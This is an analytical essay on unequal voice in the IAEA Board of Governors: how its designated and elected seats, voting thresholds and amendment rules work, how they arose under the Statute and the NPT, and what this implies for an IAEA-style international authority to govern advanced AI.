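# Unequal voice in the IAEA Board of Governors and what it implies for an international AGI authority

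## The IAEA, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the comparison with AI

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna that helps states use nuclear technology peacefully and checks that they do not turn nuclear material into weapons. It has more than 170 member countries, according to Quartz, but a Board of Governors of 35 states makes most of the important decisions, and the technologically advanced countries hold near-permanent seats on it. Inspection is also unequal. States that renounced nuclear weapons under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) must open all their peaceful nuclear activities to the agency, but the treaty does not require this of the five states that already had nuclear weapons. Since 2023 several AI developers and politicians have pointed to the IAEA, or to nuclear control generally, as a model for governing the most advanced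 AI. An AI authority modelled on the agency may have the same inequalities.

### Why states founded the agency

The IAEA was the second attempt to put nuclear technology under international control. The first began in January 1946, when the UN General Assembly created an Atomic Energy Commission in its first resolution. The United States then presented the Baruch Plan, under which states would have surrendered the technology to an international organisation with a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union refused. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) cites one interpretation from the literature, that Moscow saw the plan as a way to cement American dominance. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) draws on the archives to recount the six years of nearly fruitless debate that followed over how far inspectors could go and what they could measure.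 The UN dissolved the commission in 1952.

In his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953, President Eisenhower made a more modest proposal for an agency that would find ways to allocate nuclear material to peaceful work. Twelve states negotiated a draft statute, 86 states debated it in New York in the autumn of 1956, and the agency came into being on 29 July 1957.

The IAEA Statute gave the agency two tasks from the start. It must "accelerate and enlarge" the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity, and it must ensure, as far as it can, that its own help serves no military purpose. Verification, which the agency calls safeguards, therefore began as a condition of assistance. A state that wanted uranium or a reactor through the agency had to give inspectors access to the relevant places and records. The Statute did not require inspections of other states, but they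 could request safeguards, as could the parties to a private nuclear deal. The Statute does not distinguish between states with and without nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty introduced that distinction about a decade later.

The complaint about unequal voice is older than the agency. During the drafting of the IAEA's statute in 1956, India's delegate warned that a few industrially advanced countries would probably dominate the Board, and that the atomic age would then produce "a colonial situation as bad or worse than any" before it.

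### Who decides what

All members meet once a year in the General Conference, where each has one vote. The Conference elects part of the Board, admits new members and approves amendments to the Statute. It can discuss anything within the agency's remit, but on most questions it can only make recommendations. Its control over the budget is also limited, because it can only approve the Board's figures or return them with comments, after which the Board submits new ones.

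The Board carries out the agency's functions. It generally meets five times a year and approves safeguards agreements, according to the IAEA's *Board of Governors* page. The outgoing Board designates some of the 35 members for their nuclear technology, and the General Conference elects the others. Each member has one vote, and a simple majority decides most matters.

The Board appoints a Director General, with the General Conference's approval, to head the staff, or secretariat, for a four-year term. Neither the Director General nor the inspectors may take instructions from a government, but the Statute places the Director General under the Board's "authority" and "control".

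Under Article XII.C, inspectors who suspect a breach report it to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board. If the Board finds non-compliance, it calls on the state to remedy it and reports the matter to all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. If the state still fails to act, the Board can cut off assistance and ask for materials back. The General Conference can suspend a persistent violator's membership rights by a two-thirds vote, but only if the Board recommends it. Harsher measures, such as economic sanctions, are left to the Security Council or individual governments. Only the 35 states on the Board vote on whether a state is non-compliant, which is the main reason the allocation of seats matters beyond prestige.

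### The bargain of 1968

The NPT opened for signature on 1 July 1968. It entered into force on 5 March 1970, according to the IAEA's circular to its members, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1970). It has 191 parties.

Article IX.3 of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, in UNODA's text, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had manufactured and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states qualify: the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China, which first tested in October 1964, a little over two years before the cut-off. Every other party is a non-nuclear-weapon state and cannot later become a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty. So India, which first tested in 1974, could join only by giving up its weapons.

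Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the five nuclear-weapon states promise not to hand nuclear weapons to anyone and not to help a non-nuclear-weapon state make them (Article I). The non-nuclear-weapon states promise not to receive nuclear weapons, make them or seek help in making them (Article II). Article III also requires the non-nuclear-weapon states, but not the five, to conclude an agreement with the IAEA and accept safeguards on all nuclear material in all their peaceful activities.

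In return, Article IV of the treaty confirms an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and requires parties that can help others develop it to do so. Article VI also commits every party to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty sets more specific obligations for non-nuclear-weapon states than for the five nuclear-weapon states. A non-nuclear-weapon state must start negotiating its safeguards agreement by the day it joins and have it in force within eighteen months, and inspectors then verify what it declares. Article VI, on disarmament, is a duty to negotiate, with no deadline, no inspectors and no body with the power to find a breach. Governments have long argued about whether the five are honouring it.

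The latest round of that argument was the 2026 review conference, which closed on 22 May without an agreed document, the third such failure in a row. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the five recognised nuclear-weapon states that they were wrong to expect others to keep their non-proliferation promises if they neglected their own on disarmament, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) attributes the lack of progress partly to the Iran war and partly to the five's resistance to serious talk about disarmament. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026), reported from the conference, says that the five, despite their quarrels, worked together to strip specific disarmament commitments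 out of the draft. That is better evidence of their resistance than the collapse itself, since the last obstacle to agreement was a sentence declaring that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons.

Article X allows a party to leave the treaty on three months' notice to the other parties and the Security Council. The notice must state the "extraordinary events" that have put the country's supreme interests at risk, and the departing state judges those events itself. Only North Korea has tried to leave, announcing its withdrawal in 2003. Iran may be next. *Iran considers exiting Non-Proliferation Treaty* (John, 2026) reports that Iranian lawmakers were pushing an exit bill in September 2026. *Парламент Ирана готов в экстренном порядке принять закон о выходе из договора* (NEWSru.co.il, 2026) reports that on 23 November the head of parliament's national security committee said deputies were ready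 to pass such a law as an emergency measure.

For states that stay in the treaty, the division into two classes has no end date. The treaty originally ran for 25 years, and in 1995 the parties extended it indefinitely. Amending it requires a majority that includes all five nuclear-weapon states and every party on the IAEA Board at the time (Article VIII), so a Board seat also gives a party a veto over amendments.

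India, Israel and Pakistan, which all have nuclear weapons, have never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and neither has South Sudan, which has none. But a state can belong to the IAEA without joining the treaty. India and Pakistan, for example, both sat on the IAEA Board in 2016–17 and so could vote on whether other states were keeping safeguards obligations that neither had accepted.

### The Non-Aligned Movement

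Much of the opposition to this arrangement has come through the Non-Aligned Movement (NAM), about 120 mostly developing states. It began in 1961 among governments unwilling to join either Cold War bloc. The Movement is not an organ of the IAEA, and its members belong to several of the area groups that divide the Board's seats, but it takes common positions in both the Board and the General Conference. Its members include India and Pakistan, which have nuclear weapons, so it does not speak only for states that gave up the bomb. Solidarity among its members can matter a good deal. Hibbs (2010), in *Ten Lessons from September's IAEA Diplomacy*, traced rising conflict in the agency's two organs partly to the support that Iran and Syria enjoyed within the Movement, and partly to those states' complaints that the Director General was too gentle with Israel. In 2026 the Movement nominated Iran as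 one of the review conference's vice presidents, a largely ceremonial post, and the United States led a lengthy objection on the opening day.

### Why AI proposals reach for the IAEA

Hatz writes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) generally means AI with human-level cognitive abilities, and that superintelligence means AI that surpasses them. These definitions are too loose for an inspector to apply without first settling on a measurable threshold.

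On 22 May 2023, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence efforts. Under their proposal, an international authority would oversee any project above a certain threshold of capability or of resources such as computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, limit how widely models were deployed and set security requirements. Projects well below the threshold would face no licences or audits. Companies could adopt parts of the scheme voluntarily at first, and individual countries could follow.

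The post does not mention seats or votes. Its authors wanted "strong public oversight" and thought that people around the world should decide democratically on the limits of AI systems, but they conceded that they did not yet know how to design a mechanism for this. The proposal therefore includes inspectors like the IAEA's but does not specify who would direct them.

Hatz, who reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for AI governance, finds the same likenesses cited repeatedly: both technologies can do great good and great harm, the harm could reach whole societies, and great powers compete for the lead. Both technologies also depend on physical inputs that an inspector might count. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and training the most advanced models takes large numbers of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. OpenAI based some of its hope on this likeness.

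Critics answer that AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy, that software is hard to detect, that private firms do much of the work, and that experts disagree about the dangers. These are serious objections to copying the IAEA's methods, but weaker ones to studying its politics. The quarrel over unequal voice arose because a few states had a powerful technology and many did not, as is also true of advanced AI. Hatz notes the worry that schemes relying on a club of technologically advanced states could deepen global stratification, a charge that critics also bring against the nuclear regime.

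UN Secretary-General António Guterres backed a single AI agency in 2023. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reported that the search for one institution had faded within a year, and expected a patchwork of overlapping bodies instead. The nuclear comparison returned in September 2026, when Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of the rival company Anthropic, asked the UN Security Council for safeguards. According to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026), the French foreign minister told the same meeting that the world must regulate AI as it once had the atom, but the White House science adviser rejected any "new global governance structure".

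### Voice, obligation and enforcement

People who call the nuclear order unequal may be making any of three different complaints. Unequal voice means that some states have a larger share in decisions than others, or better access to them. Unequal obligation means that the rules demand more of some states than of others. Unequal enforcement means that two states break the same rule in much the same way but only one faces consequences.

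A body can have any one of these without the other two. Take the IAEA before the NPT. The advanced states already held designated seats on the Board, so voice was unequal. Yet any state that asked for an agency project gave the same undertakings and faced the same procedure if it broke them. (States that lacked the technology were likelier to ask, so the burden did not fall evenly in practice, but the rule was the same for all.)

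States have unequal obligations under the NPT but an equal say at its review conferences. Iran must accept safeguards on all its nuclear material, which the United States does not have to do. But the conferences work by consensus, so in 2026 Iran's refusal of one sentence counted for as much as American insistence on it. Enforcement plays no part, because a review conference has no power to punish anyone.

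Enforcement can be unfair even when members have equal voice and equal obligations. All IAEA members owe dues under one scale, and each has one vote in the General Conference. Under the Statute, a member that falls two years behind on its contributions loses its vote unless the Conference is satisfied that the failure was beyond the member's control. The Conference would be enforcing this rule unequally if it excused one debtor and refused another in the same position.

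Unequal seats, unequal duties and unequal enforcement also have separate origins in the nuclear order. The distribution of seats comes from the Statute of 1956, and the unequal duties come mainly from the treaty of 1968. Unequal enforcement, if it exists, can only show in how the Board has handled actual cases. Reforming one need not change the others. For example, giving developing countries ten more seats on the Board would not oblige France to admit more inspectors.

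## Unequal voice: how seats and votes on the Board are allotted

Under Article VI of the IAEA Statute, states can join the 35-member Board in two ways. The outgoing Board designates thirteen members for their nuclear technology, for one-year terms, and the General Conference elects twenty-two for two-year terms, eleven each September. Each member has one vote, but most states serve rarely, while some serve every year.

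### How Article VI fills the seats

The outgoing Board first designates the ten members it considers most advanced in nuclear technology, including the production of source materials such as uranium. The agency raised the number from nine to ten in 1984 to make room for China. The Board then considers eight areas: North America, Latin America, Western Europe, Eastern Europe, Africa, the Middle East and South Asia, South East Asia and the Pacific, and the Far East. If an area has none of the ten, the Board also designates that area's most advanced member. At present this adds three seats. The total depends on where the ten are located. If all ten were in Western Europe, the Board would designate seventeen members.

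The General Conference fills twenty seats by area. Latin America has five, Western Europe and Africa four each, Eastern Europe three, the Middle East and South Asia two, South East Asia and the Pacific one, and the Far East one. North America has none because its only two members, Canada and the United States, already have designated seats. Two more seats "float" between areas. One goes to a state from the Middle East and South Asia, South East Asia and the Pacific, or the Far East. The other goes to a state from Africa, the Middle East and South Asia, or South East Asia and the Pacific. The IAEA's *Article VI of the Statute* (1997) counts a floating seat as a third of a seat for each area that can compete for it, so its total for Africa is five and a third seats.

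The area groups usually settle among themselves whose turn it is, according to Mayhew. An arealess State has no group and cannot stand.

In September 2026 the Conference elected eleven members to serve until 2028 (Yicai, *国际原子能机构新增11个理事会成员国*, 2026). They joined the eleven elected a year earlier (IAEA, 2025). The table lists these twenty-two beside the thirteen designated members for 2025–26, from the IAEA's *Election of Members of the Board of Governors* (2025).

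| Area | Designated for 2025–26 | Elected and serving in 2026–27 |
|---|---|---|
| North America | Canada, United States | none |
| Latin America | Brazil | Brazil, Chile, Honduras, Mexico, Peru |
| Western Europe | France, Germany, Netherlands, United Kingdom | Belgium, Greece, Portugal, Sweden |
| Eastern Europe | Russia | Lithuania, Romania, Slovakia |
| Africa | South Africa | Angola, Niger, Nigeria, Togo |
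| Middle East and South Asia | India | Jordan, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia |
| South East Asia and the Pacific | Australia | Malaysia, New Zealand |
| Far East | China, Japan | Philippines |

Brazil appears twice because it moved from Latin America's designated seat to an elected one in September 2026. It moved because it takes turns with Argentina, not because its nuclear industry had suddenly fallen behind. In 2024, Brazil held the designated seat while Argentina joined by election (IAEA 2024). Taking turns lets both countries stay on the Board for long stretches, although the area has only one designated seat.

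Most elected members cannot do this, because a state that has held one of the twenty area seats may not take another for the following term. Saudi Arabia, for example, served from 2022 to 2024, had to sit out a year, and won a seat again in 2025, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia elected to IAEA Board of Governors* (2025). The rule does not cover the two floating seats, as Algeria noted in comments printed in the IAEA's *Article VI of the Statute* (1994). South Korea seems to have used this exemption. IAEA (2021) and IAEA (2023) both list it as newly elected, which gave it four years in a row. The rule allows that only if one of the two seats was a floating one.

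Designated members face no such bar. In 1977 the Group of 77, a caucus of developing countries, complained that no other international organisation had a rule like this and that it treated elected members worse than designated ones. The United States and Canada wanted to keep the rule. But the bar also stops the larger states in a group from occupying its seats indefinitely. Developing countries were divided over it. In the 1994 comments, Algeria asked the agency to drop the rule, while Ecuador wanted elected members to remain ineligible for re-election. Some delegations feared that dropping the rule would only create more "semi-permanent members".

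### What a designated seat is worth

A designated seat is a weaker privilege than a permanent seat on the UN Security Council. The UN Charter names the Council's five permanent members and gives each a veto. The IAEA Statute doesn't name the designated members, so the Board has to choose them every year, and none of them can block a decision alone. IAEA votes are also unweighted, unlike votes at the International Monetary Fund, where a government's voting power grows with its financial quota. In 1969 Pakistan proposed openly permanent seats for the nuclear-weapon states, on the ground that nobody else could claim them, but the proposal found little support.

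In practice the yearly choice changes very little. Twelve of the thirteen states on the 2025–26 list were also on the previous one, in the IAEA's *Election of Members of the Board of Governors* (2024): Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, France, Germany, India, Japan, Russia, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. All twelve were also on the Board in 2016–17, according to the IAEA's list for that year. Ten of them, counting Russia as the Soviet Union's successor, had designated seats on the first Board in 1957.

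In 1969, when the Board had 25 seats, the US delegate said that the designated seats already functioned as "11 de facto permanent members", according to Mayhew.

The Board can still drop a state. In 1977 it designated Egypt in place of South Africa, which was then under apartheid, and South Africa got the seat back only after apartheid ended. But removing a state is hard, because the test in the Statute is technology and a state's conduct gives the Board no clear ground for refusing it. In June 2026 the EU (2026) told the Board that it was unacceptable for Russia, a designated member, to go on violating another member's territory, but the EU took note of the new designations and accepted that they rested on Article VI.

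A designated state therefore has a continuous presence on the Board. It votes on every question that comes up, including the next year's designations, and its diplomats do not have to relearn the business after years away. The thirteen designated states need only five more votes for a majority of the full Board, so they have a large part in renewing their own seats. Iran has complained since 2015 of the Board's "self-perpetuating, quasi-permanent membership".

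Under Rule 50 of the Board's procedure, states without a seat can join its discussions but cannot vote. Defenders of the arrangement point to this access, and most governments consulted in 1994 thought it worked well. The Board made a similar arrangement in 1962, after the General Conference had failed to elect an African state. It invited Ghana and Tunisia to attend with every right of a member except the vote, which a few governors called "second-class membership".

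### How many votes carry or block a decision

Article VI.E (printed in English in East Germany's law gazette, Gesetzblatt der DDR, 1974) sets the voting rules. A majority of the members present and voting decides most questions, but the size of the budget requires two-thirds. The Board can extend the two-thirds requirement to other subjects by a simple majority, and it also needs two-thirds to choose a Director General. At least 24 of the 35 members must be present.

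A member that abstains counts as present but not as voting. Abstentions therefore lower the number of votes that either side needs. If *v* members vote yes or no, an ordinary decision needs more than *v*/2 votes in favour. A two-thirds decision needs at least 2*v*/3, so more than *v*/3 votes against will block it.

| Abstentions | Votes cast | Needed for an ordinary decision | Needed for a two-thirds decision | Votes against that block two-thirds |
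|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | 18 | 24 | 12 |
| 5 | 30 | 16 | 20 | 11 |
| 10 | 25 | 13 | 17 | 9 |
| 15 | 20 | 11 | 14 | 7 |

A finding of non-compliance is an ordinary decision, which needs only a majority of the votes cast. With ten abstentions, thirteen votes are enough. The thirteen designated members could therefore carry a finding against everyone else's opposition if they all agreed and ten other members abstained. They rarely all agree, since Russia and China are among them. A government that abstains makes it easier for the larger side to win, even if it meant to stay neutral.

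When every Board member votes, twelve can block a decision that needs a two-thirds majority. Diplomats call this the "blocking third". Belgium said in 1985 that, however regrettable this might seem, no revision of the Board had a chance unless it kept the blocking third. Mayhew does not say which countries' third Belgium meant. Western Europe has eight seats, counting designated and elected ones, and North America has two, which with Japan and Australia makes exactly twelve. Belgium was defending a Spanish plan for a Board of 44, on which blocking would have taken fifteen votes. The plan gave Western Europe eleven seats and left the others unchanged, so the same group would have had exactly fifteen. This could be a coincidence, but I suspect Belgium meant this group's third.

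Like the Western states, the members from Latin America, Africa, and the Middle East and South Asia can block a budget or a candidate for Director General if they vote together, since their fifteen seats are more than enough. A third of the Board cannot block an ordinary decision when every member votes, whichever regions its members come from.

The Board often avoids voting and looks for a text that nobody opposes. One American objection to a larger Board, in a 1987 paper, was that consensus would be harder to reach among 44 members. Consensus gives a small state on the Board more leverage than its one vote, since its objection can hold up a text, but it gives no leverage to states that are not on the Board. Consensus also lasts only as long as the majority wants it to, because any side with enough votes to win can call a vote, as happened over Iran in 2005 and 2006.

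### Seats and membership since 1957

In 1983, Egypt compared the size of the Board with the number of IAEA members to show that a shrinking share of them had a seat. The table uses Egypt's figures and adds current ones. The current membership is calculated from the amendment rule, which requires a two-thirds majority of all members. In 2025 that meant 120 states, so the agency had 179 or 180 members.

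| Year | Members | Board seats | Share of members on the Board | Designated / elected | Elected seats per 100 members without a designated seat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 60 | 23 | 38% | 13 / 10 | 21 |
| 1963 | 75 | 25 | 33% | 13 / 12 | 19 |
| 1973 | 103 | 34 | 33% | 12 / 22 | 24 |
| 2025 | about 180 | 35 | 19% | 13 / 22 | 13 |

(A paper in the IAEA's *Amendment of Article VI of the Statute* (1995) gives 57 members for 1957, which would make the first share 40%.)

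The share of member states with a seat on the Board stayed at a third from 1963 to 1973, because the Board grew along with the agency's membership. The main fall came afterwards, when membership rose by more than seventy states and the Board gained only one seat, for China. The decline was therefore less steady than Egypt suggested.

The last column better shows an ordinary member's chances. A state without a designated seat is less likely to serve on the Board than in 1957, and much less likely than in 1973, because so many more states compete for the elected seats. This is true even though designated members' share of the Board has fallen from more than half in 1957 to 37% now. If the elected seats rotated evenly, each state without a designated seat would serve about one year in eight.

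Member states have disagreed about how much this matters. Algeria said in 1994 that a third of the membership was the usual proportion in international organisations, and that the Board had fallen to about a quarter. Opponents of change replied in 1995 that some UN bodies had an even lower ratio and that the Board's small size helped it work. Argentina, which is nearly always on the Board and so had less reason to want it enlarged, also thought it was about as large as it could be without losing efficiency.

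Representation also differed between areas. In 1977 Africa had 25 of the agency's 109 members (23%) but only five of the Board's 34 seats (15%). In proportion to its membership, it would have had about eight. The Middle East and South Asia had 16 members (15%) and 10% of the seats. Pakistan said that a state in Africa or in the Middle East and South Asia waited more than nine years on average for its turn on the Board, compared with less than six elsewhere.

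Twenty years later the pattern had shifted a little. In 1997 the chairman of the Board drew up a list that assigned every member to an area by geography. Western Europe had 23 members and eight seats, or about one seat for every three states. Africa had 27 members and five and a third seats, or about one for every five states, and Eastern Europe had about the same ratio, with 20 members and four seats. Most of Western Europe's advantage came from its four designated seats. Without the designated members and their seats, Western Europe had one elected seat for roughly every five remaining states, compared with one for every six in Africa.

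### The founding dispute of 1955–56

These complaints began with the first draft of the Statute, which the United States sent to 84 governments in August 1955. It proposed a Board of sixteen members. Five seats would go to the most important contributors of technical assistance and nuclear material, and five more to other principal producers and contributors of material. The General Conference would elect only six. Israel said that no other major international organisation chose its governing body by "so tortuous a method".

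Twelve states met in Washington in early 1956 to revise the draft. Most accepted that some states should have assured seats, and a few openly called these seats permanent. The main dispute was over the second group of five. In written comments, Burma feared a "monopoly" by certain countries, and Denmark feared "a new division of nations into groups of unequal status". Egypt argued, more practically, that if superiority in atomic energy was to be the test, the countries that claimed it should have to prove it. India warned of a new "colonial situation" in the same debate.

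Belgium answered that there would be no agency without the producers of source material, so they should have seats "as a right accruing to them as producers". This was an argument from contribution, the idea that whoever supplies what an institution depends on has earned a say in running it. The argument was awkward for Belgium because its uranium came from the Congo, then a Belgian colony, whose people got no seat.

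The twelve agreed on a Board of 23, with ten seats for technologically advanced states, two for producers such as Belgium and Portugal, one for a supplier of technical assistance, and ten for elected members. For years afterwards, governments called this the "delicate balance". India's proposal for eight areas came closest to the division finally adopted, and in 1957 India received the designated seat for South Asia.

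At the full conference in New York that autumn, the negotiators united behind their draft. The Philippines proposed making the producers' and supplier's seats elected, but did not press for a vote. Liberia sought separate areas for Africa and the Middle East, which the draft had combined, and lost. Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia and Syria asked for a guarantee of two elected seats for the combined area, but also failed, on a tied vote according to South Africa's later account.

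South Africa also said that the Washington negotiators had reached an unwritten understanding that, of the three elected seats not tied to any area, two would go to Latin America and one to Africa and the Middle East. At the first election in 1957, the three seats went to Guatemala, Peru and Turkey, and Morocco, the second candidate from Africa and the Middle East, was left out. Some governments denied being party to the deal. Either way, African states had learned that they could not rely on an informal promise, and they later asked for the number of seats to be written into the Statute.

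Belgium's argument held only until 1973, when the seats for producers were abolished. A few years later Niger's delegate, on the other side of the debate, used the same reasoning, saying it would be "absurd" if the regions with the principal uranium producers could not make themselves heard on the Board.

### Should those who know the technology govern it?

The better argument for designated seats is that states with advanced nuclear programs are more competent to do the Board's work. The Board approves safeguards agreements and safety standards and reads inspectors' reports on enrichment plants, all of which a government can judge more easily if it has reactors and laboratories of its own. Such a government also has experts and equipment to lend, and the agency needs its cooperation. India itself endorsed this reasoning in 1969, when it welcomed an Italian statement that fair geographical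 representation had to be combined with the need for the most advanced states to take part "directly and continuously".

If this is the reason for the seats, somebody has to be able to say which states are the most advanced. Governments have tried to work this out at least twice. In 1988 a working group chaired by Brazil described six ways of dividing the Board among the areas:

- by the number of member states in each area
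- by population
- by the level of nuclear power development
- by nuclear research capability
- by production of source material
- by assessed financial contribution

Only nuclear power and research come close to measuring knowledge. Uranium production depends largely on geology, and financial contributions depend on wealth. The formulas would also distribute seats differently. On the 1997 list, dividing the 35 seats by number of members would give Africa seven or eight and North America one at most, while dividing them by financial contributions or nuclear power would favour the industrialised areas. The group wrote of "the futility of adopting any single factor" as the standard for an ideal Board.

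A second group, set up in 1995, tried combining many factors. Its list, which the IAEA printed in 1997, includes the number of power reactors, the capacity to enrich uranium, patents, doctorates, food irradiation and independent regulators. The list had fair support, but there was no agreement on how much each item should count. Without weights, the list cannot be used to rank states, since there is no way to compare one that has many reactors and little research with one that has few reactors and much research.

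Governments also disagreed about whether two of the items belonged on the list: a state's financial contribution, and its record on safeguards and non-proliferation, including whether it had joined the NPT. They therefore could not agree that a state's own acceptance of safeguards should count toward a seat on the Board, which judges other states' compliance. The Philippines had wanted to go further and admit only states that had joined the NPT or a comparable regime. India, which has never joined the NPT, might well have lost its seat under that rule.

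In practice the Board issues a single alphabetical list of thirteen states, without saying which ten are the most advanced in the world and which three are only the most advanced in their area. Chile complained in 1994 that the criteria were vague and lacked transparency. A consultative group could not agree on anything better, so in 1995 it agreed that the alphabetical practice was satisfactory, at least for the time being.

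The list can be checked against Article VI in one place. An area gets an extra designated seat only if it has none of the world's top ten. Western Europe has four designated members, so all four must be in the top ten. So the Board in effect placed Belgium among the world's ten most advanced nuclear states in 2024 and the Netherlands in 2025, and left out South Korea both times. South Korea has more than twenty power reactors and the Netherlands has one. The Dutch do enrich uranium on a large scale, so some ranking could put them ahead. But it is hard to think of a measure of nuclear knowledge by which Belgium drops out of the top ten just as the Netherlands enters it. A rotation among Western European governments explains the change much better.

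Five delegations had already seen the problem in 1995, when they supported a plan that included two extra seats for globally advanced states, with an informal agreement to give them to South Korea and Ukraine.

The argument from competence supports having some technically advanced states on the Board at all times, but not these particular thirteen, because nobody has shown that they are the right ones. It also does not explain why knowledge should bring a permanent vote, since the secretariat's inspectors and outside experts can advise a Board whose members all rotate. The need for the advanced states' cooperation is a stronger reason to give them votes, but that is an argument about power, and its defenders should present it as one.

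### Money and the choice of Director General

A state can also influence the agency without using its vote on the Board, most obviously by funding it. Article VI does not allot seats or votes according to financial contributions, and attempts to change this have failed. The United States argued in 1977 that financial support for the agency should count in allotting seats, but had dropped the argument by 1983. Financial contribution reappeared as one of the six formulas of 1988 and again, with a question mark beside it, in the list of 1997.

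Large contributors have more leverage when they threaten to leave. In 1982, after the General Conference rejected the credentials of Israel's delegation, the United States, the agency's largest contributor, walked out, suspended its participation and withheld money. It returned in 1983, after the agency confirmed that Israel was still a full member. Few other states could have put the agency's budget at risk by walking out. This one episode does not show that money shapes everyday decisions, and the dispute was about a member's rights rather than inspections.

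The choice of Director General matters because the Director General passes the inspectors' findings to the Board. The formal rule for choosing one is fairly even. In 2019 Rafael Grossi of Argentina won 24 votes in a closed session and Cornel Feruta of Romania won ten, according to HSToday's *IAEA Appoints New Director General*. With 34 votes cast, Grossi needed 23. The thirteen designated members could have blocked him if they had all opposed him, but so could any twelve members. Because the session was closed, the result doesn't show for certain which governments decided it.

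Holding a seat continuously matters more than the voting threshold. Grossi was the sixth head of the agency since 1957, and the United States had a seat on the Board when each of the six was chosen. A state without a designated seat that is on the Board one year in eight can expect to vote on about one appointment in eight. Because the head's term is four years, that is roughly once in thirty years.

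There is less evidence of influence over a Director General already in office, and it is mixed. In 2005 the United States opposed a third term for Mohamed ElBaradei, found too little support on the Board and gave way. In a 2009 cable that WikiLeaks later published, American diplomats reported that his successor, Yukiya Amano of Japan, was firmly on their side on the main strategic questions. The cable is weak evidence that the United States controlled what Amano did, because diplomats have reasons to send good news home. It is better evidence that the Americans had close access to him, which a government with no Board seat and a small mission in Vienna would struggle to match.

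## Why the Board's composition is hard to change

Governments have argued about the Board's seats since before the agency opened, but they have changed the number of seats only three times. The latest of these changes added one seat, for China. In 1999 the General Conference approved a much bigger enlargement, but too few members have accepted it for it to take effect yet.

### Advantage and entrenchment

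An advantage is entrenched if it lasts until somebody changes the rules and the states that hold it can block the change without anyone else's help. An elected Board member's advantage over states outside the Board is not entrenched, because it ends after two years. The five nuclear-weapon states have an entrenched advantage under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because no amendment can pass unless all five agree. A rule can also be hard to change for reasons unrelated to its beneficiaries, for instance because parliaments never get round to voting on a new one.

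Under Article XVIII of the IAEA Statute, a proposed amendment must reach the Director General at least 90 days before the General Conference considers it. The Board comments on it, and two-thirds of the members present and voting at the Conference must then approve it. Two-thirds of all IAEA members must then accept it under their own constitutional procedures and deposit their acceptances with the United States government.

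The thirteen designated members cannot stop an amendment by themselves at either stage. Blocking one at the acceptance stage would require 61 of the 180 members to withhold acceptance, so by the strict test the designated members' seats are not entrenched. But the acceptance stage still favours the existing arrangement, because a government that does nothing about an approved amendment has the same effect as one that refuses it. In a Conference vote, by contrast, an abstention lowers the number of votes needed.

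| Year | Proposed change in Board seats | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 23 to 25 | In force after 16 months |
| 1970 | 25 to 34 | In force after less than three years |
| 1977 | 34 to 39 | No vote |
| 1984 | 34 to 35 | In force after about five years |
| 1985 (Spain) | 35 to 44 | No agreement |
| 1999 | 35 to 43 | Not in force after 27 years |

### The enlargements of 1961 and 1970

The 1961 amendment added two elected seats and guaranteed three seats each to Latin America and to the combined area of Africa and the Middle East. The Soviet Union wanted to go much further and divide the Board equally among socialist, capitalist and neutral countries, to end what it called the West's "automatic voting majority", but it made no formal proposal. On the Board, only Argentina opposed the two extra seats.

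After approving the amendment by acclamation, the Conference again failed to elect an African state to the Board. India called this "somewhat amazing, to put it mildly", according to Mayhew. As a stopgap, Britain proposed inviting Ghana and Tunisia to take part without a vote, and no governor voted against it. The two countries took up their places in September 1962. The amendment came into force in February 1963, and by that autumn Congo and Morocco were voting members of the Board.

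The 1970 enlargement was more contested. Non-nuclear-weapon states had asked for a broader Board in 1968 because the new Non-Proliferation Treaty would give the agency much more to inspect. A committee of the whole Board spent more than a year on the question and at one point was considering eight rival proposals. The Board sent five texts to the Conference without recommending any of them. The Conference approved the Western-backed one over Soviet opposition, by 54 votes to 9 with 13 abstentions.

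That text offered something to both sides. Elected seats rose from twelve to twenty-two, and seats for the world's most advanced states rose from five to nine, which made room for West Germany and Italy. The text also abolished the designated seats reserved for uranium producers and a supplier of technical assistance. Four states had been eligible for the producers' seats, and two of them, Czechoslovakia and Poland, opposed the text and lost. So states can lose a privilege on the Board against their wishes if enough other states, including powerful ones, want the change.

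### The push from 1977, and China's seat

In 1977 Bangladesh, Egypt, Libya, Nigeria and Pakistan asked for five more elected seats on the Board, three for Africa and two for the Middle East and South Asia. Britain doubted that a larger Board would stay efficient, or that members wanted the extra work. Other members feared that a concession to two areas would lead the others to ask for seats too. A year later the sponsors cut their request to one extra seat for each of the two areas, but this failed too. By 1980 the Board's chairman counted four groups: supporters of two extra seats, supporters of five, governments that wanted to rethink Article VI entirely, and the undecided.

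Members had also changed how they decided. In 1970 they had voted when they could not agree, but after 1977 they kept looking for a text that everyone could accept. Senegal reminded them that the previous enlargement had passed by a vote, yet the sponsors never forced one on the 1977 proposal. They may have expected to lose, or feared that an amendment passed against the industrialised states' wishes would never collect enough acceptances. As long as members sought consensus, any opponent, including a designated member, had a veto that the Statute does not provide.

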